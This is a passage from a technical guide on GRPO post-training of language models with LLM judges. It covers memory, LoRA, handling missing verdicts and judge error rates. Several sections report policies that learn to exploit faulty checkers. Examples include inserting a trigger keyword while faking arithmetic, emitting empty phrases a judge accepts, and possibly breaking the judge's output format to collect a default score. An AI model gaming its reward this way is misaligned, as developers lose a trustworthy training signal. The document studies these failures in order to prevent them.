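Low precision is riskier for the policy. *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, and the model reached 86.96% on GSM8K at 16 bits. With 4-bit training and generation, accuracy fell to 82.03% in one number format and 73.31% in another. Keeping only generation at high precision recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. At 8 bits the loss is smaller, but *FP8-RL* (2026) warns that generating in 8 bits while training in 16 widens the mismatch between the model that generates the responses and the one that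 learns from them.

### Loading the policy and the judge in turn

If judging starts only after the policy has finished writing, the two models don't need to be on the GPU at the same time. The GPU then needs only enough memory for the largest phase, rather than for all phases combined.

The 190 GB example might fit on a single 80 GB card if the program keeps the 32-bit weights and Adam's two averages (84 GB) in main memory and loads the other models onto the card only when it needs them. Updating then takes 28 GB plus activations, generation 14 GB plus the cache, and judging 64 GB plus the judge's own cache. The computer needs around 180 GB of main memory to do this.

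Moving data adds about 4.3 seconds to each step, or 36 minutes over 500 steps, assuming a transfer rate of 25 GB per second. Loading the judge takes 2.6 seconds, and nothing has to be copied back because the judge never changes. Returning the policy's weights takes 0.6 seconds, and exchanging gradients and updated weights with main memory takes 1.1. Running the optimizer on the CPU is also slower. Loading the judge from a disk at 3 GB per second would instead take 21 seconds per step, or about three hours over 500 steps. Because the two models take turns, the judge also can't score early responses while the policy writes the rest.

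Yin and colleagues kept the optimizer's data in main memory and generated responses on the training GPUs, but did not measure how much time this added. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) moved only the reference model off the GPUs in a GRPO run with an 8-billion-parameter policy. The reference model is a good first candidate to move because it only processes finished responses.

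### Running the judge elsewhere

A judge on another machine uses none of the memory the policy needs. Liu and colleagues measured a median delay of 1.01 seconds per batch of 64 responses with one remote judge, GPT-4o-mini. Two remote judges, called one after the other, took 2.06 seconds per batch, which adds up to less than four minutes over the 100-step run. These judges wrote a single rating with little or no reasoning.

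A rented judge can still be quantized without the developer knowing. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that a service which passes requests on to several hosts may offer a model at different precisions under one name and switch between hosts without notice. Developers should specify the host as well as the model, turn off automatic switching and record which host answered each request.

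The training machine's CPU can also run the judge, but only when the workload is light. Reading a token takes about two operations per weight, so a 1.7-billion-parameter judge needs about 20 quadrillion operations to read the 5.76 million input tokens per step in the earlier example. At an assumed 2 trillion operations per second, a CPU would take 2.7 hours per step. Reusing the text that several calls share would cut this to about half an hour, which is still too slow. A run with 64 responses per step and one call per response would take under three minutes. Rule-based checkers also run well on a CPU.

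### LoRA for the policy

LoRA saves more memory than any other change to the policy, and it also reduces computation. For each weight matrix, full training needs three large multiplications per token, one to compute the output and two to compute gradients. LoRA skips the gradient of the frozen matrix, which leaves slightly more than two thirds of the work.

In an early test, *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) used low-rank adaptation to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO on two A100 GPUs instead of the eight that full training needed. The policy and value model shared one GPU, and the reference and reward models shared the other. The resulting policy beat an older OpenAI model in 47.5% of comparisons, against 46.7% for a published, fully trained policy. Dropping the KL penalty did no harm,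 so the reference model may also be unnecessary.

Whether LoRA learns as well as full training is less settled. Thinking Machines Lab compared them on mathematics problems with an answer key, using the best learning rate for each, and found that LoRA matched full training even at rank 1. The proposed explanation is that rewards contain little information. If every reward is either right or wrong, training on 10,000 problems with 32 responses each provides at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million weights. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work, reports that LoRA matched the reward curve of full training for a 3-billion-parameter model over 500 steps, using much less memory.

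Yin and colleagues, also working on mathematics, reached a different conclusion. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy started at an average accuracy of 40.5%. Full training raised it to 44.9% and LoRA at rank 32 raised it to 42.5%, but LoRA at rank 1 did not improve it. A variant called DoRA, which learns the size and direction of each weight update separately, reached 46.6%.

The learning rate may explain much of the disagreement. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate for full training. Yin and colleagues used one rate for all methods, and the other rates they tried for LoRA were lower. Rank 16 also scored 1.4 points higher than rank 32 in their tests, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

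### A better judge that brought no gain

For rubric judges, the most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three rewards, using both full fine-tuning and rank-32 LoRA for each. The scores below are on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, where the untrained model scored 0.266.

| Reward | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 0.295 |
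| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed responses discarded | 0.330 | 0.295 |

Changing the judges improved results by as much as 0.034 under full training but not at all under LoRA. A developer who used LoRA to save memory would have wasted any money spent on better judges.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the adapter lacked capacity. This seems inconsistent with the information argument, because the adapter had, by calculation, about 66 million weights and the run produced only 6,400 rewards. A low learning rate seems more likely. LoRA and full training both used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for 100 steps, but Thinking Machines Lab has preliminary evidence that LoRA needs about 15 times the full-training rate in runs that short. The training reward also rose more slowly in the LoRA run with GPT-4o-mini. Repeating the three LoRA runs at a higher rate would test this explanation.

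Response length also complicates the comparison. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, answers averaged 1,629 characters under LoRA and 3,869 under full training. The paper's text gives 1,058 and 2,930 instead, but answers are much shorter under LoRA in both pairs. The test's 1,024-token limit cut off 42.9% of the fully trained policy's answers and 1.4% of the LoRA policy's. When the limit was 8,192 tokens, the policies fully trained with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 as judges scored 0.339 and 0.338, so these two judges may not differ in quality. Each score has an interval of about ±0.02, and the comparison covers one small policy in one subject.

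The result still justifies piloting two judges under LoRA before paying for the better one. If both produce the same policy, the learning rate is the first thing to change.

### One base model for both

LoRA also lets the policy and the judge share one copy of the frozen base weights. Each has its own adapter, and the server chooses the adapter for each request. Thinking Machines Lab notes that common inference programs can already serve many adapters at once this way. A trained rank-16 judge adapter needs no optimizer state, so it would add only about 0.09 GB to a 7B policy. A linear probe like Xie and colleagues' would add even less.

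Sharing a base model makes the judge's ability depend on the policy's base, and a 7-billion-parameter judge takes longer to read a response than a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The two may also share blind spots. Kim and Choi detected hidden transfer of preferences only when the judge and the policy came from the same family, so a shared base is the least favorable case. The two can't share a base if training updates all of the policy's weights, because each update would also change the judge.

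### Shorter responses

Halving the maximum response length halves the cache for the response text and roughly halves the activations. It also speeds up generation and judging. But a hard limit cuts off long answers, and a judge may then penalize a good answer for being incomplete. A length penalty is gentler, and it worked for Liu and colleagues' medical answers, where much of the added length did not improve the score. Mathematical reasoning may need long responses, and a limit set too low would prevent the policy from solving its hardest problems.

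### What to cut first

When memory runs short, a sensible order is the following.

1. Process fewer responses at once, and recompute activations instead of storing them. The update stays essentially the same but takes longer.
2. Move the judge to another machine, or load it in turn with the policy. Keep the reference model and the optimizer's data in main memory.
3. Store the judge in 8 bits. Go to 4 bits only with a judge of about 4 billion parameters or more, and compare its advantages with the original's.
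4. Train the policy with LoRA, starting at about ten times the learning rate for full training.
5. Replace the judge with a smaller one, as Roy Dipta and colleagues did to fit their run on a single GPU.
6. Shorten the responses. Lower the precision of the policy's own generation only after that.

The first two steps take extra time but don't change the verdicts or the learning method. The third can change verdicts, but the developer can count the changes within hours, without training anything. The last three affect what the policy learns, and only a trial run can reveal the damage. This order is an inference from separate experiments. A team with little main memory should move LoRA to the top, since it removes about 111 GB from the 190 GB budget, 97 GB from the policy's training data and 14 GB from the reference copy.

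## When verdicts do not arrive

Moving the judge to another machine frees memory for the policy, but some verdicts may then never reach the training program. A call can time out, or the provider can reject it because the run is sending too many at once. The judge may refuse to grade an answer about drug overdoses, or write a verdict that the program can't convert into a score. The provider may also change or withdraw the judge during the run.

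Even rare failures affect many groups when a rubric judge marks one criterion per call. A group of eight responses, marked on an average of 7.5 criteria, needs 60 calls. If 1% of calls fail at random, 45% of groups will lack at least one verdict. The program must then assign a reward to each affected response or leave it out of the update.

### The effect of a default score

Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a prompt, four correct and four wrong, and the judge scores the correct ones 1 and the wrong ones 0. The verdict on one correct response never arrives. The table shows the advantages GRPO computes, depending on how that response is handled.

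| Treatment of the missing verdict | Response without a verdict | Three other correct responses | Four wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed, the verdict arrives | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Give it 0 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Give it 0.5 | +0.13 | +1.21 | −0.94 |
| Give it the average of the other seven | 0 | +1.23 | −0.93 |
| Leave it out | None | +1.15 | −0.87 |

If a correct answer gets a default reward of 0 because its verdict is missing, the update makes that answer less likely. Leaving the response out avoids this, and the other seven responses keep roughly the advantages they should have. Giving it the average reward of the others, as Liu and colleagues did for disputed responses, has nearly the same effect as leaving it out.

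A default of 0.5 does little harm here only because about half the responses are correct. On a hard prompt where the other seven are wrong, 0.5 is the highest score in the group, and the response without a verdict gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. On an easy prompt where the other seven are correct, the response without a verdict gets −2.65.

AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning with LLM-as-a-judge*, an April 2026 guide from Amazon's cloud business, nevertheless recommends returning a "neutral" 0.5 after an error so that the whole training step does not fail. It reports no comparison with other ways of handling errors. A score of 0.5 is neutral on a scale from 0 to 1, but in the guide's own example a judge rates comments on legal contracts from 1 to 5, so an unconverted 0.5 would be lower than the worst possible rating. Sample code in AWS's *实现奖励功能*, a Chinese-language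 guide to writing reward functions, returns no score when a call fails. This is safer if the training program recognizes that the score is missing and doesn't convert it to 0.

If all eight calls fail and every response gets the same default, all the advantages are zero and the policy gets no learning signal from the prompt. If the loss includes a KL penalty, only that penalty still updates the policy, moving it back toward the reference model. A complete outage therefore mostly wastes computing time, while a partial one can train the policy in the wrong direction.

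With a rubric, recording a missing verdict as 0 can lower or raise a response's score. In the earlier example with weights of 5, 3, 1 and −1, the response scored 0.9. If the verdict on its most important criterion went missing and the program recorded a 0, the score would drop to 0.4. But a 0 on the pitfall means that the response avoided it, so if that verdict went missing, an otherwise identical response that fell into the pitfall would score 0.9 instead of 0.8. The program can avoid both errors by dropping the affected criterion for all eight responses, which keeps the comparison fair.

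### Failures that depend on the response

Random failures do limited damage even when missing verdicts default to 0. If a share q of verdicts goes missing regardless of content, the judge's true-positive rate, false-positive rate and J are all multiplied by 1 − q. Losing 5% of verdicts would reduce a J of 0.80 to 0.76. By Gupta and Joshi's account of random errors, this mainly slows learning.

Timeouts are rarely random, because a judge needs longer to read a long response and may write more about it. Suppose 60% of short answers and 70% of long ones are correct, but the verdict is missing for 2% of the short answers and 30% of the long ones. If missing verdicts default to a reward of 0, short answers earn an average of 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.59 and long ones 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The policy learns to write shorter answers even though longer ones are more often correct. The default acts as a length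 penalty that the developer did not intend, and the reward curve would not show it.

Leaving out the missing cases restores the averages of 60% and 70%, although long answers then contribute to fewer updates. This doesn't help if every answer above a certain length times out, because the policy gets no information about those answers. The developer then has to raise the time limit or shorten the responses.

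A service's default settings can cause this problem. AWS customers can run their reward code on Lambda, which by default stops a function after 3 seconds. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* advises raising the limit for complex evaluations, to a maximum of 15 minutes. Under the default, a judge that needs 5 seconds per call, as in the earlier cost example, would never finish. One that needs 2 to 4 seconds would finish mainly on short responses.

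A judge's refusals can act as a penalty on a subject. If the judge refuses to grade the most specific of eight answers about medication doses and the program gives that answer a 0, the policy learns to be vague. If the judge refuses all eight, the prompt has no effect, and the subject is unintentionally dropped from training.

A default higher than the usual score creates the opposite incentive. If the policy averages 0.125 on hard prompts and the default is 0.5, it gains from any text that prevents the judge from returning a readable verdict. It might learn to write extremely long answers or to include symbols that disrupt the format of the judge's reply. This is the best argument for scoring unreadable verdicts as 0.

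Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used that default in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on questions from scientific documents, with 32 responses to each question. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, marked each response against all its criteria in one structured reply, and the program gave a 0 whenever it could not parse the reply. On new questions, the policy's score from the same judge rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key, rose from 24.2% to 32.3%, so the zeros did not prevent learning.

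The experiment had one run and no comparison run that handled unreadable verdicts differently. Responses with a reward of 0 became rarer during training, but a 0 could also mean that a readable verdict had found no criterion met, so the decline doesn't show whether the policy learned to write answers that were easier to grade. A larger group reduces the effect of a missing verdict on the other responses, but not on the response whose verdict is missing. If 16 of 32 responses are correct and one of the correct ones gets a 0 by mistake, its advantage is −0.94, while the advantages of the others stay close to ±1.

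It seems reasonable to handle a missing verdict according to its cause. If a program can confirm that the response broke a stated rule, such as a required format, a reward of 0 is legitimate. If the network or the judge failed, the response should not be penalized. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, made a similar distinction when training agents to plan trips. They gave attempts with format errors a 0. They included attempts that exceeded the length limit in the group's average and standard deviation, but did not train the policy on them directly.

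### A broken judge prompt that won

A default can do more damage when nobody knows the program is using it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system for improving a judge's instructions. The judge rated code quality from 1 to 5, a second language model rewrote the instructions, and a program kept the version whose ratings were closest to reference scores.

In one attempt, the second model replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote ordinary prose without the expected rating fields. The parser caught the resulting errors and silently entered a 3 for every quality. The original judge had given scattered 4s and 5s. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program selected the broken prompt as the best version.

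A constant score can have a lower average error than a judge. If the reference scores for three programs are 2, 3 and 4 and a judge gives 4, 4 and 5, its average error is 1.33. Giving every program a 3 reduces the error to 0.67, although that score does not depend on the code.

This system selected a judge prompt rather than training a policy. In GRPO, giving every response a 3 would stop the policy from learning. The same parser would do more harm if it failed on only some responses, because those would get a 3 and outscore any response whose rating was parsed as 1 or 2.

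Wahi also reports a default that corrupted the reference labels. A program that converted reviewers' feedback into labels marked a contract clause as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. It therefore marked one agreement as compliant even though required tax clauses were missing. The system treated the agent's correct objection as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from its instructions.

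The opposite error occurred when a new prompt asked for a list instead of a single object. The agent's answers were correct, but the scoring script could not read the list and crashed. The surrounding software then either halted completely or gave a good prompt a score of zero, depending on how it handled the crash.

Wahi's remedy for such format changes is to check that a new prompt still parses and still asks for the agreed output format before accepting it. It is unclear whether automatic checks would have caught the placeholder, because Wahi writes that only a human audit found it but also lists it among the 13 changes that automatic checks rejected or reversed.

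### A fallback procedure

Cloud providers document several ways to handle missing verdicts, but neither AWS nor Bhattarai and colleagues tested one fallback against another. Based on the calculations above, the steps below are listed from the smallest change to the reward to the largest, except for pausing.

1. Retry errors that may clear. AWS recommends exponential backoff, in which the program waits longer after each failure, and its sample code doubles the wait each time. If 1% of calls fail independently, two retries would leave about 2 gaps among the 1.92 million calls in the earlier example. Real failures tend to cluster, so the program also needs a deadline for the whole step.
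2. Leave out the response if its verdict is still missing. Once a group has lost several responses, drop the whole group. With only two left, GRPO turns any difference between their scores into advantages of +1 and −1, however small the difference. Requiring six of eight is a cautious starting point. The program can draw another prompt to refill the batch.
3. Have a second judge score the whole group if the first one refuses or stays unavailable. Scores that the first judge already gave to that group must not enter the calculation.
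4. Use rule-based checks alone if neither judge is available and the rules measure something worth learning, such as a correct final answer. If the only rules concern format and length, the policy will learn only format and length, so pausing is better.
5. Save the policy and the optimizer's data, and pause. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, eight idle GPUs cost $144 over a six-hour outage. For a short outage, that is probably a better use of money than training on a poor reward. Some hosted services have a function for this, including the one in Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, which lets customers pause a job, inspect saved versions and resume.

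The program must check why a call failed before it retries. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a blog's practice material for AWS developers, recommends retrying after rate limits, timeouts and temporary server errors, but not after invalid requests or missing permissions. A prompt too long for the judge will fail every time, so retrying it only adds delay. Retrying after an unreadable verdict may work if the judge's output has some randomness, but at temperature 0 the judge will probably make the same mistake unless the program also enforces the output format.

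### Why a second judge must score the whole group

Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are equally good. The main judge would give each 0.70, and the backup would give each 0.69. If either judge scores all eight, every advantage is zero. If the main judge scores seven and the backup scores the last one, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38.

The false difference would be just as large if the backup's score were 0.50, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Even a nearly perfect match between the two scales is therefore not enough when a group's responses are close in quality. Scoring the whole group with the backup judge solves the problem, because GRPO then removes any constant difference between the judges and any difference in spread.

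The scales still matter if the reward has other parts. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.1 from the scores of long answers. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.2 under the main judge and 0.1 under the backup, the deduction is twice as large relative to the spread of scores after the switch. Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, would also make smaller updates with the backup.

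To align the scales, the developer has both judges score the same few hundred stored responses and converts a backup score s with

$$s' = m_A + \frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_B}\,(s - m_B)$$

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each judge's scores, with A for the main judge and B for the backup. If the main judge has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the backup has 0.50 and 0.10, a backup score of 0.60 becomes 0.90.

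This conversion can't correct for the two judges ranking responses differently. The stored responses should therefore include complete groups, so that the developer can compare the advantages that the two judges produce. If the advantages often have opposite signs, the backup judge would train a different policy, and pausing is safer. AWS also recommends comparing scores from several judges, but to find blind spots.

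### When the judge changes during the run

Changing the judge model's version has the same effect as switching to a second judge, except that the developer may not know about it. If the provider replaces the model during a batch, some groups will contain scores from both versions. The developer should request a fixed version rather than a general model name that the provider can redirect, and record the version that the service reports with each verdict.

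Periodically rescoring reference responses also catches changes to the judge that leave its version name the same. If the score changes across 400 responses have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a standard error of 0.01, so an average drop of 0.05 would be clear evidence that the judge had changed. The developer can go back to the last policy saved before the change. AWS's contract-review run saved the policy every 32 steps, so returning to the latest saved version would have lost at most 32 steps of training.

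Sometimes a provider shuts down the entire service. OpenAI is phasing out its graders, the scoring functions customers used in its reinforcement fine-tuning service, along with the training and evaluation workflows they support. If a provider gives notice, the developer should have the old judge score a large sample of the policy's current responses before the shutdown. If the provider's terms allow it, the developer can use these scores to calibrate a replacement or train a small judge. The reference evaluator should score the policy just before the judge changes and again some steps later.

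### Failure records and a stopping threshold

A single error count doesn't distinguish an overloaded server from a judge's refusal to grade an answer. OpenAI's grader response format has separate fields for a model grader's unreadable output, refusals and server failures. Microsoft's service reports parse errors next to the average reward. AWS's *Running evaluations and interpreting results* lists uncaught errors in the reward code as a cause of missing results.

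A useful record for each response contains its length, the judge's version, the type of error, the number of retries, and whether the program used, replaced or dropped the verdict. Developers should also watch the distribution of rewards, because a sudden increase in identical rewards may mean the program is substituting a default value for missing verdicts. A marker such as "missing" is easier to find than a number that could also be a real score.

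No experiment described here measured how many missing verdicts a GRPO run can tolerate. The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who made between 0% and 10% of tool calls fail at random while training a 3-billion-parameter travel agent. In a test without failures, the agent's success rate changed little for training failure rates up to 5% but dropped clearly at 10%.

These figures are only an analogy for missing verdicts. The agent saw an error message and could react to it, and its final plan still received a score, whereas a missing verdict affects the reward itself. The percentages also measure different things, since the 5% failure rate applies to each tool call. Successful attempts in the agents' earlier training data averaged about nine calls, and at that rate more than a third of attempts of that length would include at least one failure.

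A developer therefore has to choose a threshold by judgment. One option is to pause training when more than 5% of responses in a step still lack a verdict after all retries. With 512 responses per step, that means at least 26 missing verdicts. If the normal rate is 1%, or about 5 per step, chance alone would almost never produce so many. A second alarm should compare the rate of missing verdicts among the longest quarter of responses with the rate among the rest over about ten steps, since the overall rate can stay below 5% while most of the failures fall on long answers.

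Before the run begins, the developer can test the whole procedure by making the judge time out on chosen responses, return prose instead of a score, and refuse a prompt, then checking that the program handles each case as planned. Running the judge once with an empty rubric is also worthwhile, because if a score comes back, either the program made it up or the judge gave it without a standard.

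## When the judge gives wrong verdicts

A program can detect a missing verdict, but a wrong verdict looks like any other score. Training can still work with a surprising number of wrong verdicts if the errors are random, but even rare errors may make it fail if the policy can learn to cause them.

### How J scales the signal

Suppose each response is either good (r = 1) or bad (r = 0), and the judge gives it a verdict v of 1 or 0. With FPR for the judge's false-positive rate and FNR for its false-negative rate, the average verdict is

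$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid r] = \text{FPR} + (1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR})\,r$$

The factor in brackets is J, since 1 − FNR is the true-positive rate.

If a share q of the group is good, the group's average verdict is FPR + Jq. GRPO subtracts this average from every score, which on average leaves

$$(\text{FPR} + J r) - (\text{FPR} + J q) = J\,(r - q)$$

The false-positive rate cancels, which leaves a perfect judge's signal, r − q, multiplied by J.

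The next table compares a large judge that accepts 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones with a smaller judge that accepts 80% and 50%. Half of the responses are good.

| | Perfect judge | Large judge | Small judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average verdict on good responses | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average verdict on bad responses | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Group average | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
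| Good responses after subtraction | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Bad responses after subtraction | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.15 |

The large judge is right 80% of the time and the small one 65%. This 15-point difference halves the training signal.

GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the verdicts. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of good responses then exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ, which is 1.22 for the large judge and 0.63 for the small one. In the paper's analysis, bad responses become rarer if J is positive and more common if it is negative, and training has no direction if J is zero. Halving J roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same point.

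J can be positive even when most of the accepted responses are bad. If only one response in eight is good, the small judge accepts more than four bad responses for every good one. But good responses receive an average reward of 0.8 and bad ones 0.5, so over many groups the updates favor the good ones.

This result assumes that errors are random, meaning that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is good. A real judge's mistakes usually also depend on the response's wording, length or subject.

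### How much random error runs have survived

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by adding errors to unit test results. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 programming problems for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting and no KL penalty. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
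| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim that random errors only delay learning has weaker support, because the policies trained at J = 0.3 had made less than half the full gain when the runs ended. Their accuracy was still rising, but nobody knows whether it would have reached 20.8%.

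False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. The formula J/σ offers an explanation. When few answers are correct, a judge that makes only false negatives accepts very little, so σ is small and the advantages are large. At the policy's initial accuracy, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. (The real difference is smaller, since many groups of eight would contain no accepted response at all.)

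Some policies tolerate far more noise than others. Gupta and Joshi summarize an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which flipping the rewards for 40% of questions left J at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was higher, at 0.4.

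Memorization may partly explain the Qwen result. Gupta and Joshi report that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reproduced the remaining text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated calculations. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards, but random or incorrect rewards produced at most small and unstable gains.

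Real judges' errors also seem to do more damage than expected from J. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If good and bad responses were equally common, 81% accuracy would mean a J of 0.62, which should have been more than enough for the policy to improve. In another study they cite, flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, but replacing a 30-billion-parameter verifier with a 4-billion-parameter one lowered the best reward from 0.871 to 0.704.

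Faulty answer keys are a different case because the error is fixed in the question's key, and the policy cannot cause it. The error can still do harm when the wrong key matches an answer that the model already tends to give. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training on such keys led to 8% to 10% lower accuracy than training on correct ones. A policy trained only on wrong keys did no better than one rewarded only for the format of its answers.

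Incomplete unit tests did less harm in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). The policies received undeserved rewards, close to half of them for code with real bugs, but training did not make these false positives more common in any of three model families. Gupta and Joshi add that accuracy on held-out problems was unaffected. The tests still distinguished correct code from incorrect code on average, and the policies apparently found no general way to exploit the gaps in them.

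### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with exploitable ones. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, with an exact checker as the source of truth, and added one faulty rule at a time. The table gives the share of 500 new problems that each policy solved, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

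| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with keyword A | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with keyword B | 0.6% | 2.0% |

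Random errors and false negatives mostly delayed learning. The policies dropped the format the checker rejected. Even when a checker rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen recovered by answering in Chinese.

The two keyword rules were equally wrong but had very different effects. At the start, about a fifth of answers were correct, so an ordinary response received an average reward of 0.2, while one with the keyword received 1. GRPO therefore made responses with the keyword more common, along with other features those responses usually had. Keyword A appeared in ordinary worked solutions, so the policy kept most of its arithmetic and its progress leveled off. Keyword B appeared in responses that only appeared to carry out the calculation, and the policy learned to fake the calculation too and state an arbitrary result.

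To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a feature t as

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

where S_t is the set of responses that contain the feature and A* is the advantage under the exact checker. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, so correct ones have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If the feature appears in one correct response and three wrong ones, C is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5.

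They then trained OLMo in separate runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four examples show why the sign of C alone does not predict the result.

| Responses with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A harmful phrase disappeared if it was rare at the start and became dominant if it was common. Helpful phrases spread whether they started out rare or common. Learning leveled off once the checker accepted nearly everything.

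An initial error rate can therefore be badly misleading. If 10% of wrong responses contained keyword B and the checker made no other mistakes, J would be 0.9, higher than for either judge in the first example. Once the policy learns to use the keyword every time, the false-positive rate is 100% and J is zero. A checker with a lower initial error rate can also produce worse policies. When the checker accepted near misses only above or only below the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at first than when it accepted both, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo.

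Whether an error is dangerous also depends on the policy and on how consistently the error occurs. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced keyword B during training, so the faulty rule did not harm it. When the rule applied only half the time, the policies in the main experiment did not exploit keyword B and learned almost normally.

These were artificial errors in simple arithmetic, but language-model judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's responses became the same empty phrase because the judge accepted it. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly within about 170 steps. When researchers built eight biases into a rubric judge, policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps, so a 50-step pilot would have missed all six.

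### Why error rates change during a run

A judge's error rates can rise even if the judge never changes. Suppose it accepts 10% of obvious mistakes and 80% of subtle ones. If nine out of ten bad responses contain obvious mistakes, its false-positive rate is 17%. Training removes the obvious mistakes first, because the judge usually catches them. Once the two kinds are equally common, the false-positive rate is 45%, even though the policy is making fewer mistakes overall.

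Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no answer key. Its true-negative rate, the share of bad responses it rejects, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as it judged stronger models. For the strongest models, its J could therefore be at most 0.17, even if it accepted every correct response. The comparison used different models rather than one policy during training, so they treat drift of this size in actual runs as a hypothesis.

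A fresh labeled sample of the policy's responses can reveal such drift. With 200 good and 200 bad responses, an estimated J of 0.6 has a margin of about ±0.08, which is small enough to detect a fall to 0.3.

### Why a second judge may repeat the mistake

Requiring two judges to both accept a response is a good defense if their mistakes are independent. With two copies of the large judge from the first example, good responses would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and bad ones 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so J would rise from 0.60 to 0.72. If the two made exactly the same mistakes, J would stay at 0.60 and judging would take twice as much compute.

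Real panels are closer to the second case than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges would carry as much information as a panel of k judges, using

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

where φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For nine judges, φ̄ was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At the same correlation, two judges would be worth 1.44 votes, and no number of additional judges could bring the total above 2.56.

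Using a larger judge does not necessarily prevent wrong verdicts. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges, from a 20-billion-parameter model to leading closed models, on scoring how AI agents called software tools. On the hardest requests, without a reference solution, all six agreed with a rule-based scorer at similar rates, between 77% and 82%. The judges may still have failed on different cases, and some of their disagreement with the scorer may come from the requests, which the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous. For such requests, a reference solution or a run of the tools would help more than another judge's verdict.

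### Judge errors and rubric errors

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward bad answers if the rubric leaves out something important. For example, a medical rubric may reward an answer for naming three possible causes and recommending a doctor's visit but have no criterion that penalizes false statements. An answer that does both and also recommends a dangerous dose would get full marks, even from a better judge.

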